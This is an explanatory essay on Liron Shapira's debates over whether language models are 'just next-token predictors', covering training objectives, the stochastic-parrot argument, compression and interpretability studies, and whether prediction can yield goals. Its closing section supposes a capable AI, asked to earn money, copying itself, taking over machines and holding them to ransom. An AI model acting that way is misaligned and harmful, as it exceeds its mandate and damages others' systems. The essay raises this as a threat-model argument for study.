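# Liron Shapira's answers to the claim that language models only predict the next token

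## What "just a next-token predictor" means, and who Shapira is

Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast and YouTube show about whether advanced artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. Many of the people he argues with hold that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only predict the next word, and that such a system can't be very capable or very dangerous. People who make this objection call a model "just a next-token predictor", a "stochastic parrot" or "autocomplete". The objection starts from a true statement about how engineers build these systems.

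### Text one token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A much simpler program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the reply is complete.

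USC's *What Could the Model Have Said?* (2026) is a classroom exercise that lets students watch this in TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They type "The most important thing about education is" and see the ten most likely continuations, ranked. The temperature setting makes the odds more even or less even, and another setting limits the draw to the fifty most likely tokens. Because the model supplies odds and the token drawn is often not the most likely one, the common description of a model as picking the most likely word is slightly off.

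The odds come from training. Developers take an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ), summed over t = 1, 2, …, T

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a training text in order, T is the number of tokens, t is a position in the text, and θ stands for all the model's parameters. The expression p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ) is the probability the model assigned to the actual token at position t, given only the tokens before it. The sign Σ means "add up over all positions", and L, the loss, is the total penalty.

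Suppose the next word of the text is "mat". If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.5, the penalty at that position is −log 0.5, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.01 the penalty is about 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. An algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the total penalty.

Adding the logarithms of the token probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and their product is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The sum therefore scores the model on entire documents as well as on individual tokens. In suitable units, it also measures how small a file the model could compress those documents into. The formula has no term for truth or meaning, and it doesn't restrict how the model arrives at its probabilities.

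### Base models and assistants

A model at this stage is called a base model. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of instructions and good replies, on human ratings, and through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

The journalist Kelsey Piper compared the two stages in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in The Argument. She was responding to Tyler Austin Harper, who had written in The Atlantic that language models write by statistical guesswork about words, without thinking. Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented president who resigned "under fire". When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 produced a rambling passage about a Mrs. Taylor and an old letter,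 because a base model treats an instruction as more text to continue. Claude wrote a mediocre poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year. Piper concluded that next-token prediction is something today's assistants can do, but a poor description of what they are.

A reader objected in the comments that every language model at every stage is a next-token predictor. The reader said that post-training shifts the probabilities, but that almost all the information was already in the base model. The reader is right about the mechanics, since an assistant still computes probabilities for each token and software still draws one. Piper also goes too far in crediting almost all intelligent behaviour to the later stages. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) note that pre-training, the stage that makes a base model, still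 takes the vast majority of the data and computing. But they add that it is now often wrong to say that developers train models *only* to predict the next token.

Post-training changes what "prediction" means. A base model's probabilities estimate how existing text continues. After post-training, the probabilities lean towards replies that raters preferred or that solved a problem, so they no longer estimate how any existing text continues. Whether post-training also gives the model goals is a separate question.

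Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, explain the change with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. By contrast, people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the philosophers say its makers never reworked the formula for that job, so it remains a water displacer. They compare language models to Play-Doh because post-training reworks the models for a new use. This seems a fair argument about what to call the models, though a sceptic could accept the new name and still doubt that they understand anything.

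### The stochastic parrot

The best-known version of the objection predates ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". The paper argued that language pairs forms with meanings, but training text contains only the forms. Speakers also use language to convey something to a listener whose state of mind they can partly guess. On this view, readers supply the coherence they find in a model's output.

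Bender and colleagues knew how fluent the models had become. They reproduced a passage in which GPT-3, then a pure base model, sustained a series of questions and answers about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary force. This is well beyond Piper's GPT-2, which suggests that part of Piper's contrast comes from the older model's small size, a weakness Piper admits. Bender and colleagues also thought a large enough model might "cheat its way through" tests of understanding, and did not forecast low scores in their 2021 paper. They asked what anyone would have learned if a model passed that way.

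They warned of several harms. One training procedure had emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person, and the people most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit. Text from the web overrepresents the views of privileged people, and models can amplify its prejudices. Extremists could mass-produce recruitment material. Fluent errors could mislead people, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Several of these dangers get worse as the text gets more convincing, yet people now often use the phrase to reassure.

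Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, explained the phrase "stochastic parrot" in an October 2024 interview, published as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Unsafe AI for Education*. Bender said it is better to trace the image to the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. When one interviewer objected that the models produce new sentences, Bender replied that "stochastic" already covers this. The word means random according to a probability distribution, so the system parrots without repeating its sources word for word. Bender considers the phrase a plain description of a language model, and an insult only when someone applies it to people.

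Bender also said that a model's output is true or useful only by chance. This fits the formula for base training if "by chance" means only that nobody built truth into the objective. But if it means that correct answers are a matter of luck, it is a claim about performance, which would be false if a model answered unfamiliar questions correctly far more often than it would by guessing.

### Three claims in one phrase

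Predictor and parrot are separate charges, as Grzankowski and colleagues point out. A word-predicting mechanism might in principle make use of meaning, while real parrots mimic sounds and predict nothing. Everyday argument runs the two together and usually adds a forecast. There are at least three claims to pull apart:

- a claim about training: developers trained the model to predict the next token;
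- a claim about inner workings: inside the model there is only the matching of word patterns, with no representation of the things the words describe;
- a claim about limits: a system of this kind can never understand, plan, discover anything new or threaten anyone.

The claim about training is true of base models and incomplete for assistants. Neither of the other claims follows from it.

The loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, not on how it computes them. After the words "three plus three is", a stored table of phrases and a procedure that adds numbers will both put a high probability on "six" and get the same score. The adding procedure does better on sums that never appeared in the training text. People have to test a given model or look inside it to find out which of the two it contains, because the label "next-token predictor" fits both. Grzankowski and colleagues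 imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both are next-token predictors, so the label doesn't explain why the baseball model can list the no-hitters of the 1970s but can't tell anyone how to whisk an egg.

Hussain and colleagues object to the word "just". They use "Justaism", a name they credit to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for the habit of dismissing a system under a simple description without specifying the capacity it supposedly lacks. They parody the habit by calling humans "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors only for reproductive success, yet that simple criterion produced complex brains. Scott Alexander drew the same comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an Astral Codex Ten post replying to Piper's commenters. He wrote that a person working on a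 maths problem is not thinking about having children, even though reproduction shaped the brain that does the maths.

The comparison with evolution defeats the inference, because one counterexample is enough to break the rule that simple objectives always yield simple systems. It does not show that predicting text can produce as much complexity as evolution did. Hussain and colleagues concede that the environment of early humans may have been richer than any collection of online text, and that pressures such as competition for resources may have mattered. They do not argue that language models think.

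Cappelen and Dever (2025) go further in *Going Whole Hog*. They call the same mistake the "Just an X" fallacy and hold that models like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more cautious. It says that arguments against machine minds based on how the machines came about are not decisive and often assume their conclusion.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the original parrot argument, which includes both what models lack (meaning) and why (their training text contains none). Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt arguments that separate form from meaning, including earlier work by Bender, and call them important conceptual progress. Showing that "just" is a bad argument therefore doesn't refute Bender's argument, and anyone who wants to reject it has to address the premise about meaning.

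### Shapira and Doom Debates

Shapira has a computer science degree from Berkeley, has worked as a software engineer and founded a company that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator. Since 2007 he has read Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the idea that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* (2025), he said he agrees with 95% of what Yudkowsky writes. He started the podcast Doom Debates in 2024. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, he said its purpose is to make the public more afraid of AI and to raise the standard of argument about it. He puts the chance of doom at 50% by 2040. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, puts the risk below 1%.

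For years Shapira assumed there were decades to spare, but ChatGPT changed his mind. He recalls that while people were still calling it "just a stochastic parrot", someone described the walls and doors of a room to it, and it drew the room in keyboard characters. Shapira called that "deep understanding", though it is only one anecdote. He has since narrowed his definition, saying that a system understands a concept if it can answer all the questions about it. He says he has little insight into consciousness. He is therefore mostly addressing the claim about limits, and he and Bender can be making different claims when they disagree about "understanding".

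The dispute matters to Shapira because it comes early in his argument for catastrophe. He calls that argument the Doom Train, with a stop for each objection at which a passenger might get off. At a live event, *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, the first claim he invited people to challenge was "Godlike ASI Is Coming Soon", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Someone who thinks language models only recombine what they have read will see no sign of superintelligence in their progress, and so has no reason to ask whether anyone could control it. Grzankowski and colleagues, philosophers with no part in his show, write that if everyone were convinced that AI systems are just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why they might pose an existential threat. Answering this objection still leaves the others open, and Piper, who never wants to hear "stochastic parrot" again,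 thinks there are still reasons on both sides about whether AI will turn against people.

The argument comes up in several formats. Some episodes are long debates with a single guest, such as *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), in which Shapira debates a cognitive scientist who is among the best-known critics of language models. In reaction episodes, Shapira plays other people's interviews and answers them as they go. At the end of the month he takes live calls, and he particularly asks for callers with unorthodox opinions. At the live event, challengers queued on stage with fifteen minutes for each topic, and half the audience could end a challenger's turn by raising flags. He also argues in posts on X. In March 2026 he released on *Doom Debates* a 2023 exchange with the AI researcher Quintin Pope that took place on Twitter, as X was then called, so an argument in a recent episode may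 have been about much weaker models than today's.

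## Does predicting text require understanding what it describes?

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has made one of the fuller cases that language models process text without understanding what it describes. He once ran large physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and he tends to think about AI in terms of statistics and simulation. He explained his view to Nathan Labenz in *AI Safety Regulations*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Shapira responded the same year in a reaction episode, which he later republished as *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*.

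### Casado's case

Casado said that language models "basically do kernel smoothing". Kernel smoothing is a statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging the known values around it, with the closest ones counting most. Someone could guess the rent of a flat this way, from the rents of similar flats nearby. In symbols:

ŷ(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new case, the xᵢ are the known cases, the yᵢ are their values, and K is a weight that shrinks as a known case gets less like the new one. On this account, a model returns roughly the average response in its data. It does well where examples are plentiful and badly where they are rare, and Casado thinks the world consists largely of rare cases. He didn't deny that models produce new things, since a point halfway between two known points is new.

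Casado also offered an explanation for why averaging works so well on language. He said people have spent some 3,000 years reducing a very complicated universe to words. "Tree", for example, is a useful but somewhat arbitrary abstraction. We could talk about branches or cells instead, a whole aspen grove can be one tree, and the same word covers toys and cartoons. Human writers have therefore already put a great deal of order into text, and Casado fully expects a model to recover that order, as a compression program would. But he doesn't think a model can get from the text back to the world. "You can't describe something and get back the universe," he said.

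Labenz objected that researchers had isolated some thirty million features inside Claude, each a direction in the model's internal activity. When they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about little else. Labenz thought this looked like meaning. Casado answered, "There's structure. That's very different than meaning." His distinction is close to Bender's between form and meaning, although Casado reaches it from statistics and uses it to forecast what models will be able to do.

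### Is a model averaging?

Shapira called "kernel smoothing" a dog whistle for "stochastic parrot". His technical reply was that a transformer, the network design behind these models, has many layers and is not linear. Any chain of linear steps, each of which only scales and adds its inputs, is equivalent to a single linear step. Nonlinear steps in between prevent this, and later layers can work on quantities that earlier layers have computed. Shapira also asked what an "average response" could mean when someone describes a scene in five sentences and gets a picture of it that nobody has drawn before.

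Casado is partly right about a transformer's components. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head's output as a linear combination of its inputs, which is a weighted average. But the head averages over the tokens in the current prompt, with weights that depend on training, rather than over passages retrieved from the training corpus.

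Nonlinearity by itself is a weaker reply than Shapira suggests, because a kernel smoother can also trace a curve. The number of layers matters more. Casado conceded in passing that the mechanism is "more complex than that", and Shapira said he can't explain how the model works, calling it "a black box". This part of the exchange shows that "averaging" is a poor summary, but it doesn't settle what the layers compute.

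### From prediction to compression

Shapira's positive argument is that better prediction is better compression, that better compression requires "a deeper generator of the next token", and that "sufficiently deep structure is meaning".

The first step is mathematical. A good coding scheme uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.25 takes 2 bits. A million tokens would therefore take about 19 kilobytes at the first probability and 250 kilobytes at the second. The sender and receiver run the same model, so the sender transmits only enough to identify the actual next token, which is very little when the model expected it. The total number of bits is the training loss from the previous section with logarithms in base 2, so lowering the loss also shrinks the file. However, the receiver needs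 a copy of the model, which may be far bigger than the text.

Shapira's example was the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress part of Wikipedia, and he remembered the corpus as "about 100 gigabytes". The contest's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives one gigabyte. The record entry compresses this to about 110 megabytes, or roughly 0.9 bits per character. The smaller figure strengthens his complaint that the contest is too small to register progress in AI, since a model with several billion parameters is larger than the entire file. The essay *Hutter Prize* makes the same complaint, describing the contest as "marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws" (the patterns that link a model's performance to its size and data).

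Shapira expected a better contest to show file sizes falling as models improve. But Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that a language model compressed some datasets less well than others even though it had modelled them more accurately. They also judged the model impractical for compression because it took so much time and computing.

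Casado used compression to argue the opposite. As he recalled, a recent paper showed that a model was accurate when its training text compressed well with gzip, a standard compression program. To him this suggested that the model was only learning structure in the text. He didn't name the paper and Shapira hadn't seen it, but the most likely candidate is *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024).

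Pandey wrote six artificial grammars of increasing complexity and trained models of six sizes, from about four million to 1.4 billion parameters, on sequences the grammars generated. With gzip, the simplest data shrank to about 11% of its original size and the most complex to about 61%. Models learned the more compressible data faster. For data that was harder to compress, the best use of a fixed amount of computation shifted from larger models towards more data. The paper's result is that gzip-compressibility predicts how models scale, which is narrower than the result Casado described. It also can't settle a dispute about meaning, because the "sentences" were strings of integers that referred to nothing.

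Shapira answered the gzip point by saying that gzip can't detect deep structure. It shortens a file by finding repeated strings and giving common symbols short codes. It would find little repetition in a file that lists a planet's position every week for a century, but a short program containing the law of gravity and a starting position could regenerate the list. Shapira thinks text resembles that file because actors and objects in a world gave rise to it, so a model under enough pressure to compress text will end up representing them.

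*World Model + Next Token Prediction = Answer Prediction* (Miessler, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's general claim that "any well-posed problem is isomorphic to 'predict the next token of the answer'", meaning that either form of the problem can be translated into the other without loss. Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the factors has to factor each product, which is far harder. Predicting text can therefore demand more ability than its writers had. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. One reply there agreed that the task isn't limited to human-level ability but called parts of the reasoning confused.

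This defeats the claim that predicting tokens is inherently shallow, but it doesn't show how well any actual model does it. Training on web text also rewards predicting the next token of what people on the web tend to write, which may not be the next token of the correct answer. Miessler, who admires the remark, says that the quality of a token predictor depends on its model of the universe. Shapira and Casado disagree about whether training produces such a model.

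### The object on the table

Shapira's favourite evidence comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In an interview, LeCun said he didn't think a machine could become intelligent purely from text. He gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone can see that the object will move with the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

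In 2023 Shapira posted the clip on Twitter and added a test in which he typed LeCun's problem into GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and it answered correctly. The post went viral. In the Casado episode he added that later models attribute the result to friction, and that people can change the object and the wording considerably and the models still answer correctly. He argued that because only the physical situation has to stay the same, the models must be mapping the words onto something like a physical model.

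One right answer may reflect training data. The web is full of physics homework, accounts of the tablecloth trick and advice on moving furniture. LeCun even stated the answer while posing the problem, so a transcript of the interview would contain it. But LeCun's argument fails either way, because either the answer was in the training text, which he said was impossible, or the model inferred it from other text.

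The objection is stronger against Shapira's further claim about a physical model. Changing a book to a cup leaves the answer the same, so a model that only loosely associated "on the table" with "moves with the table" would pass most of his variations. A better test would include cases where the answer changes, such as a marble in place of the book or a sudden yank in place of a push. Shapira reports no such set of cases and no success rate. The example does refute a confident "never", which is mostly what he uses it for.

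### Looking inside the networks

Researchers can also look for a world model directly. An early and much-cited example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023. They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained probes, simple programs that estimate some quantity from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover which squares were occupied and by whom. Many people took this as proof that predicting a sequence can produce a model of what the sequence describes.

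A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not necessarily that the network uses it. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such information by changing its internal activity and watching the output. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens as numbers with no character counts attached. To place a break correctly, it has to work out the line width and how much of the current line is used, then judge whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku was predicting the breaks in the right places with high probability.

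They found that Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a twisting curve in six dimensions. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that a separate dimension for every possible count would be wasteful and a single dimension would be too coarse, so the model uses a number in between. Certain attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, so that the two align when the end of the line is near. Another part of the network compares the space left with the length of the likely next word.

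When the researchers overwrote the count with the values for a different count, the predicted line break changed to match. When they deleted the six-dimensional region, the model got worse at predicting line breaks but hardly changed on other tokens. The characters "@@" mark positions in records of changes to computer code, and inserting them into ordinary prose misdirected some of the counting heads and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

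This is strong evidence against the claim that models only match word patterns, because Haiku computes a quantity that doesn't appear in its input and then uses it. But the quantity describes the layout of a page, so the study is weaker evidence about whether models represent tables, planets or people.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Shapira's argument comes from a close version of his planetary-file example, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws, turned the positions into tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next one. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions scored an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

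They then trained the same network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

A network that had found this law should have needed only a few examples to predict forces, but this network's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described the predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which makes no physical sense. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times.

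Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. Their transformer and their Mamba model, a network of a different design, each chose a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. But when they trained Mamba models to reconstruct the board, the models often got pieces wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. They had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move. Learning to predict moves still helped with other tasks. After further training, the transformer could tell which colour had more pieces about 96% of the time, against 75% for a transformer trained only on that task.

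They also ran a small test on three leading models in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and ten true force values and asked it to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the test measures whether a model can identify the law unprompted. All three models have since been superseded.

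Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the planetary failure and traced part of it to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and nothing told the network at the start of training which bins were close together in space. It never learned an accurate map, so it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the network more robust, and varied how many past positions it received.

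| Past positions visible | Reading the force from the network (R²) | Reading the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given only two positions, the network computed forces, as Newton did. Given a hundred, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path and continued the curve, which is how Kepler described orbits decades before the law of gravity. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

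This is a problem for the second step of Shapira's argument, because the better predictor had the shallower account of its subject. Training rewards whatever lowers the error on the training data, which may be the underlying law or a good summary of its effects. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. On the other hand, an ellipse is much more than a list of remembered positions, and Casado's picture of averaging over nearby examples doesn't fit that network either. The networks were also small and trained only on orbits. A model trained on physics textbooks, engineering reports and news has many more uses for a representation of gravity, though nobody can assume that it has one without testing for it.

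### Is deep structure meaning?

Shapira told listeners that language models have already solved the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols come to be about things in the world when they are explicitly connected only to other symbols. The usual illustration is a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, never to an actual horse or river.

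Shapira's first answer was that the meaning of a token is "its relationship to other symbols". This redefines the problem, because the dictionary already contains many such relationships and the reader still can't work out what the words mean. Relationships alone also don't determine what every word means. If everyone had always written "left" for right and "right" for left, the relationships among the words would be the same, and a reader couldn't tell from them which side was which.

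A few minutes later he gave a better answer. He said that meaning is having internal models that correspond to structures in reality. That goes beyond the dictionary, and researchers can test it with experiments like the ones above. He expected such a correspondence because, he argued, the universe is orderly enough to have natural divisions. An alien looking at a forest would pick out whole trees, not two and a half of them. This argument is persuasive for trees and cells, but less so for a word like "weed", which groups plants by whether people want them.

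To show that GPT-4 had the concept of a tree, Shapira asked it to invent a new kind of tree in music. It proposed a "Harmonic Growth Tree", in which harmonies branch out from a main one and fold back into it. A Google search for the name found nothing. The name may be new, but music theorists have drawn harmony as branching trees since at least the 1980s, so the example is weak evidence that the model's idea was new. It does suggest that the model can apply the concept sensibly beyond literal trees.

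Even a perfect correspondence might not satisfy someone with Bender's view, who would ask what makes an internal state *about* trees when the model has never encountered one. A model trained only on text has a second-hand connection to trees, through writers who had seen them. People know Napoleon second-hand too, though they learned words like "man" and "hat" from direct experience. I don't think the experiments can decide whether a wholly second-hand connection is enough, because the disagreement is partly about what "meaning" should cover. The objection loses some force once a model also takes in images, as Shapira pointed out when he mentioned systems that go from raw pixels to naming the objects in a scene.

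Shapira's argument about danger requires a weaker claim than this, because it depends on what the models can do. He told Casado that someone could accept that a model's structure maps onto meaning and still argue that the model can't reason about rare situations, since "those are two totally separate points".

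## Can a system trained to predict text pursue goals?

A system could represent the world accurately, as an atlas does, without trying to change it. Shapira's argument for catastrophe requires systems that pursue outcomes, but many people who call language models next-token predictors assume that a predictor has no aims beyond those expressed in its training text.

The podcaster Theo Jaffee put a hopeful version of this assumption to Shapira in December 2023, in an interview that Shapira later republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?* In Jaffee's version, if AIs only approximate their training set and predict the next token, then a model trained on overwhelmingly kind and loving text should be kind and loving too, and filtering the text well enough would probably make it safe.

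### Kind data, cruel evolution

Shapira called this "level skipping", meaning that it infers the character of a product from the character of the training process that made it. Survival of the fittest is brutal, yet many of the people it produced are kind. Scott Alexander, for example, had recently donated a kidney. Jaffee suggested that Alexander did it for the satisfaction of helping someone. Shapira agreed, and said this was where the inference fails. Evolution gave people emotions, which now drive what they do, and evolution's cruelty doesn't carry over through that extra layer.

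Jaffee found this encouraging, since a process that turned ruthless animals into people who donate kidneys might also make AI kind. Shapira agreed that kind AIs are possible but denied that kind data guarantee one. He gave the example of a very nice man who tramples ants on his way to do something nice because it never occurs to him that the ants matter.

So the argument removes Jaffee's guarantee but doesn't predict what will happen instead. It also compares evolution with text prediction, which are rather different kinds of training. Evolution only preserved the genes of those who left descendants, without providing examples of how to behave, while text prediction scores the behaviour itself. When the next line of a conversation is a kind reply, training penalises a model for expecting an unkind one. Kindness in the training text therefore shapes a model's output much more directly than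 the brutality of evolution shapes a person's character.

Alexander noticed a related flaw in his own version of the analogy. In the Astral Codex Ten post that compares predicting tokens with reproducing, he admits that the comparison is "slightly off", because it sets an outer process beside an inner one. He separates the levels roughly like this:

| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
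| What designed the learner | Evolution, selecting for reproduction | AI companies, seeking profit |
| How the learner learns | Predicting what the senses will report next | Predicting the next token |
| What the learning builds | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably a model of the world too |

The second row relies on predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by predicting incoming sensations and correcting its errors. If Alexander's levels are right, evolution corresponds to the company, and kind training text is more like a kind upbringing. Upbringing influences character but guarantees nothing, so Jaffee's suggestion seems partly right.

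Alexander was answering people who say that AIs don't really think, and his levels don't fully explain goals. Predictive coding, as he describes it, explains how someone who meets a tiger knows that it will pounce, but it doesn't by itself explain why the person runs. People also feel pain, fear and hunger, and a model that has only learned to predict text has no obvious equivalent.

### Beavers and the Moon

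Shapira also told Jaffee that the parrot argument reminded him of behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour as learned reactions to stimuli. In his telling, a behaviourist of the 1950s would have said that nobody really thinks and "we're all stochastic parrots". Psychologists had to learn that a brain runs algorithms and holds a lot of information that affects what it does next. Shapira thinks people who say a model only repeats its data will have to learn the same thing.

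That is a reasonable reply to anyone who denies that much happens inside a model, but Shapira aimed it partly at Quintin Pope, who accepted that models reason. Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, put the chance of doom at 4%. He and Shapira had debated two months earlier, in the exchange released as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* in 2026. Pope said that models "vacuum up reasoning" along with everything else in their data, and that the data determine what they reason well about and what they use the reasoning for.

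Pope's general claim was that a system's abilities "very closely hew to the structure and the geometry of the data". To write moving poetry, for example, an AI needs examples that people have marked as good or bad, or it needs to try out poems and see which ones make people cry. Both methods leave a record that humans can at least partly read, and Pope thought developers could use it to control the system's behavior.

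Shapira answered by comparing humans with beavers. He said evolution trained beavers to build dams, with each generation building them a little better, but humans reached the Moon even though no feedback loop had ever taught their brains to launch rockets, as he told Jaffee. He expects an AI to go beyond its training in the same way. By Shapira's account, Pope replied that people had learned the necessary orbital mechanics from physics textbooks. Shapira disagreed, telling Jaffee, "I'm pretty sure we just reasoned it out."

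Both descriptions are incomplete. The rocket engineers had textbooks, but somebody had to work out the contents first, and the engineers couldn't look up how to land on the Moon because nobody had been there. But they didn't get there by reasoning alone. Many of their rockets blew up, and earlier crews orbited the Moon and rehearsed the descent before Apollo 11 landed, so the engineers got feedback on the task itself within a few years.

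Shapira's best objection was that Pope could connect any human insight to some earlier data, so no example could ever be evidence against his view. But Pope's view did imply predictions. He expected that by 2028 AI would program as well as the best human in every computer language at once, because code is plentiful. He doubted it would be able to clone a strawberry cell by cell, because there is little relevant data or theory.

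Shapira then asked how Pope, observing the Earth a million years ago, could have predicted that a species would leave it. Pope said he would have looked at how knowledge accumulates. When a beaver dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. A species that passes on what it learns should improve enormously faster than evolution alone allows, and Pope thinks this explains the human leap without predicting a similar one for AI. His answer explains the speed of the leap well, but it explains less about why people wanted to go to the Moon, which matters more to the question of goals.

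Jaffee gave an answer that he attributed to Pope and to Nora Belrose, another AI optimist. He argued that humans care about what their inborn reward systems taught them to care about in a particular environment, and never aimed to have as many babies as possible. So to predict what an AI will aim for, one should look at what its training rewards, much as one would look at a person's lifetime of learning. This seems right, and it weakens the evolution analogy as evidence about AI. The analogy still shows that a training process can produce creatures with aims the process never had, but whether an AI would acquire aims, and which ones, depends on details the analogy leaves out.

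At the end Shapira said he had "slightly updated" and that the textbook account of the Moon had convinced him least. Pope agreed that this was among the weaker parts of his case and that it remained somewhat mysterious how far anyone can reason beyond their data. But he said that even if AIs did learn to choose actions for their consequences in unfamiliar territory, their training data would still determine what they used that ability for.

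### A short goal and a large engine

Shapira's own theory begins with what he calls goal-to-action mapping. The ideal version is a machine that takes any goal and returns the action most likely to bring it about:

a* = argmax P(G | a), taken over all available actions a

Here G is the set of outcomes that satisfy the goal, P(G | a) is the probability of getting one of them after action a, and a* is the action that makes this probability highest. No computer could do this calculation in full for the real world. Shapira regards human thinking as a rough approximation of it and thinks AI companies are building better approximations.

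Shapira told Jaffee that the machinery for achieving goals, which calculates P in the formula, is huge, but the goal itself, G, may take only "a few sentences of English". Someone could replace a good goal with a terrible one without changing the machinery. This is why he describes a sufficiently capable chatbot as a few bits of specification away from a "world-ender".

Shapira gave the example of asking for a script that would set up a web server and earn money. GPT-4 couldn't write one that worked, and he took that as the reason it was safe. He argued that a much smarter system would find that a script could earn more by copying itself, taking over other machines and holding some of them to ransom. Nobody would have to ask for a virus, because such ideas "are logically connected to your question".

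He had a similar answer for people who said that a chatbot only answers questions. If the answers are good enough, a few lines of code can send the model the question "What should I do next?", carry out the reply and repeat. Early attempts such as Auto-GPT did this badly because the answers were sloppy. In a 2026 episode with Harlan Stewart, Shapira described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as Auto-GPT's direct successor. He was right that chatbots would be easy to turn into agents once their answers improved, and it was a mistake to rely on the difference for safety.

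The claim about swapping goals is weaker. In a chess program the goal is a separate piece, and a programmer could make the program play to lose by changing one line. A prompt to a language model is also short, but the model's response depends on the whole network, including anything it learned to refuse in training. Pope objected to the formula on the grounds that language models don't search through possible futures for the highest score. He said they imitate sequences of actions that have worked before, which he considers much safer.

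Shapira replies that a model like Claude must contain a "goal engine" that others could run without the model's personality, which he compares to a driver. He gives one reason for expecting such a part. To anticipate an opponent, a system has to set its own preferences aside and work out what would achieve the opponent's aims. It has to do the same to predict text about generals, burglars or chess players. So training on prediction can reward the skill of finding actions that achieve a goal, even in a system that has no goal of its own. It doesn't follow that the skill sits in a module that somebody could separate with a small change to the code, and neither Shapira nor Stewart cites an experiment that found such a module.

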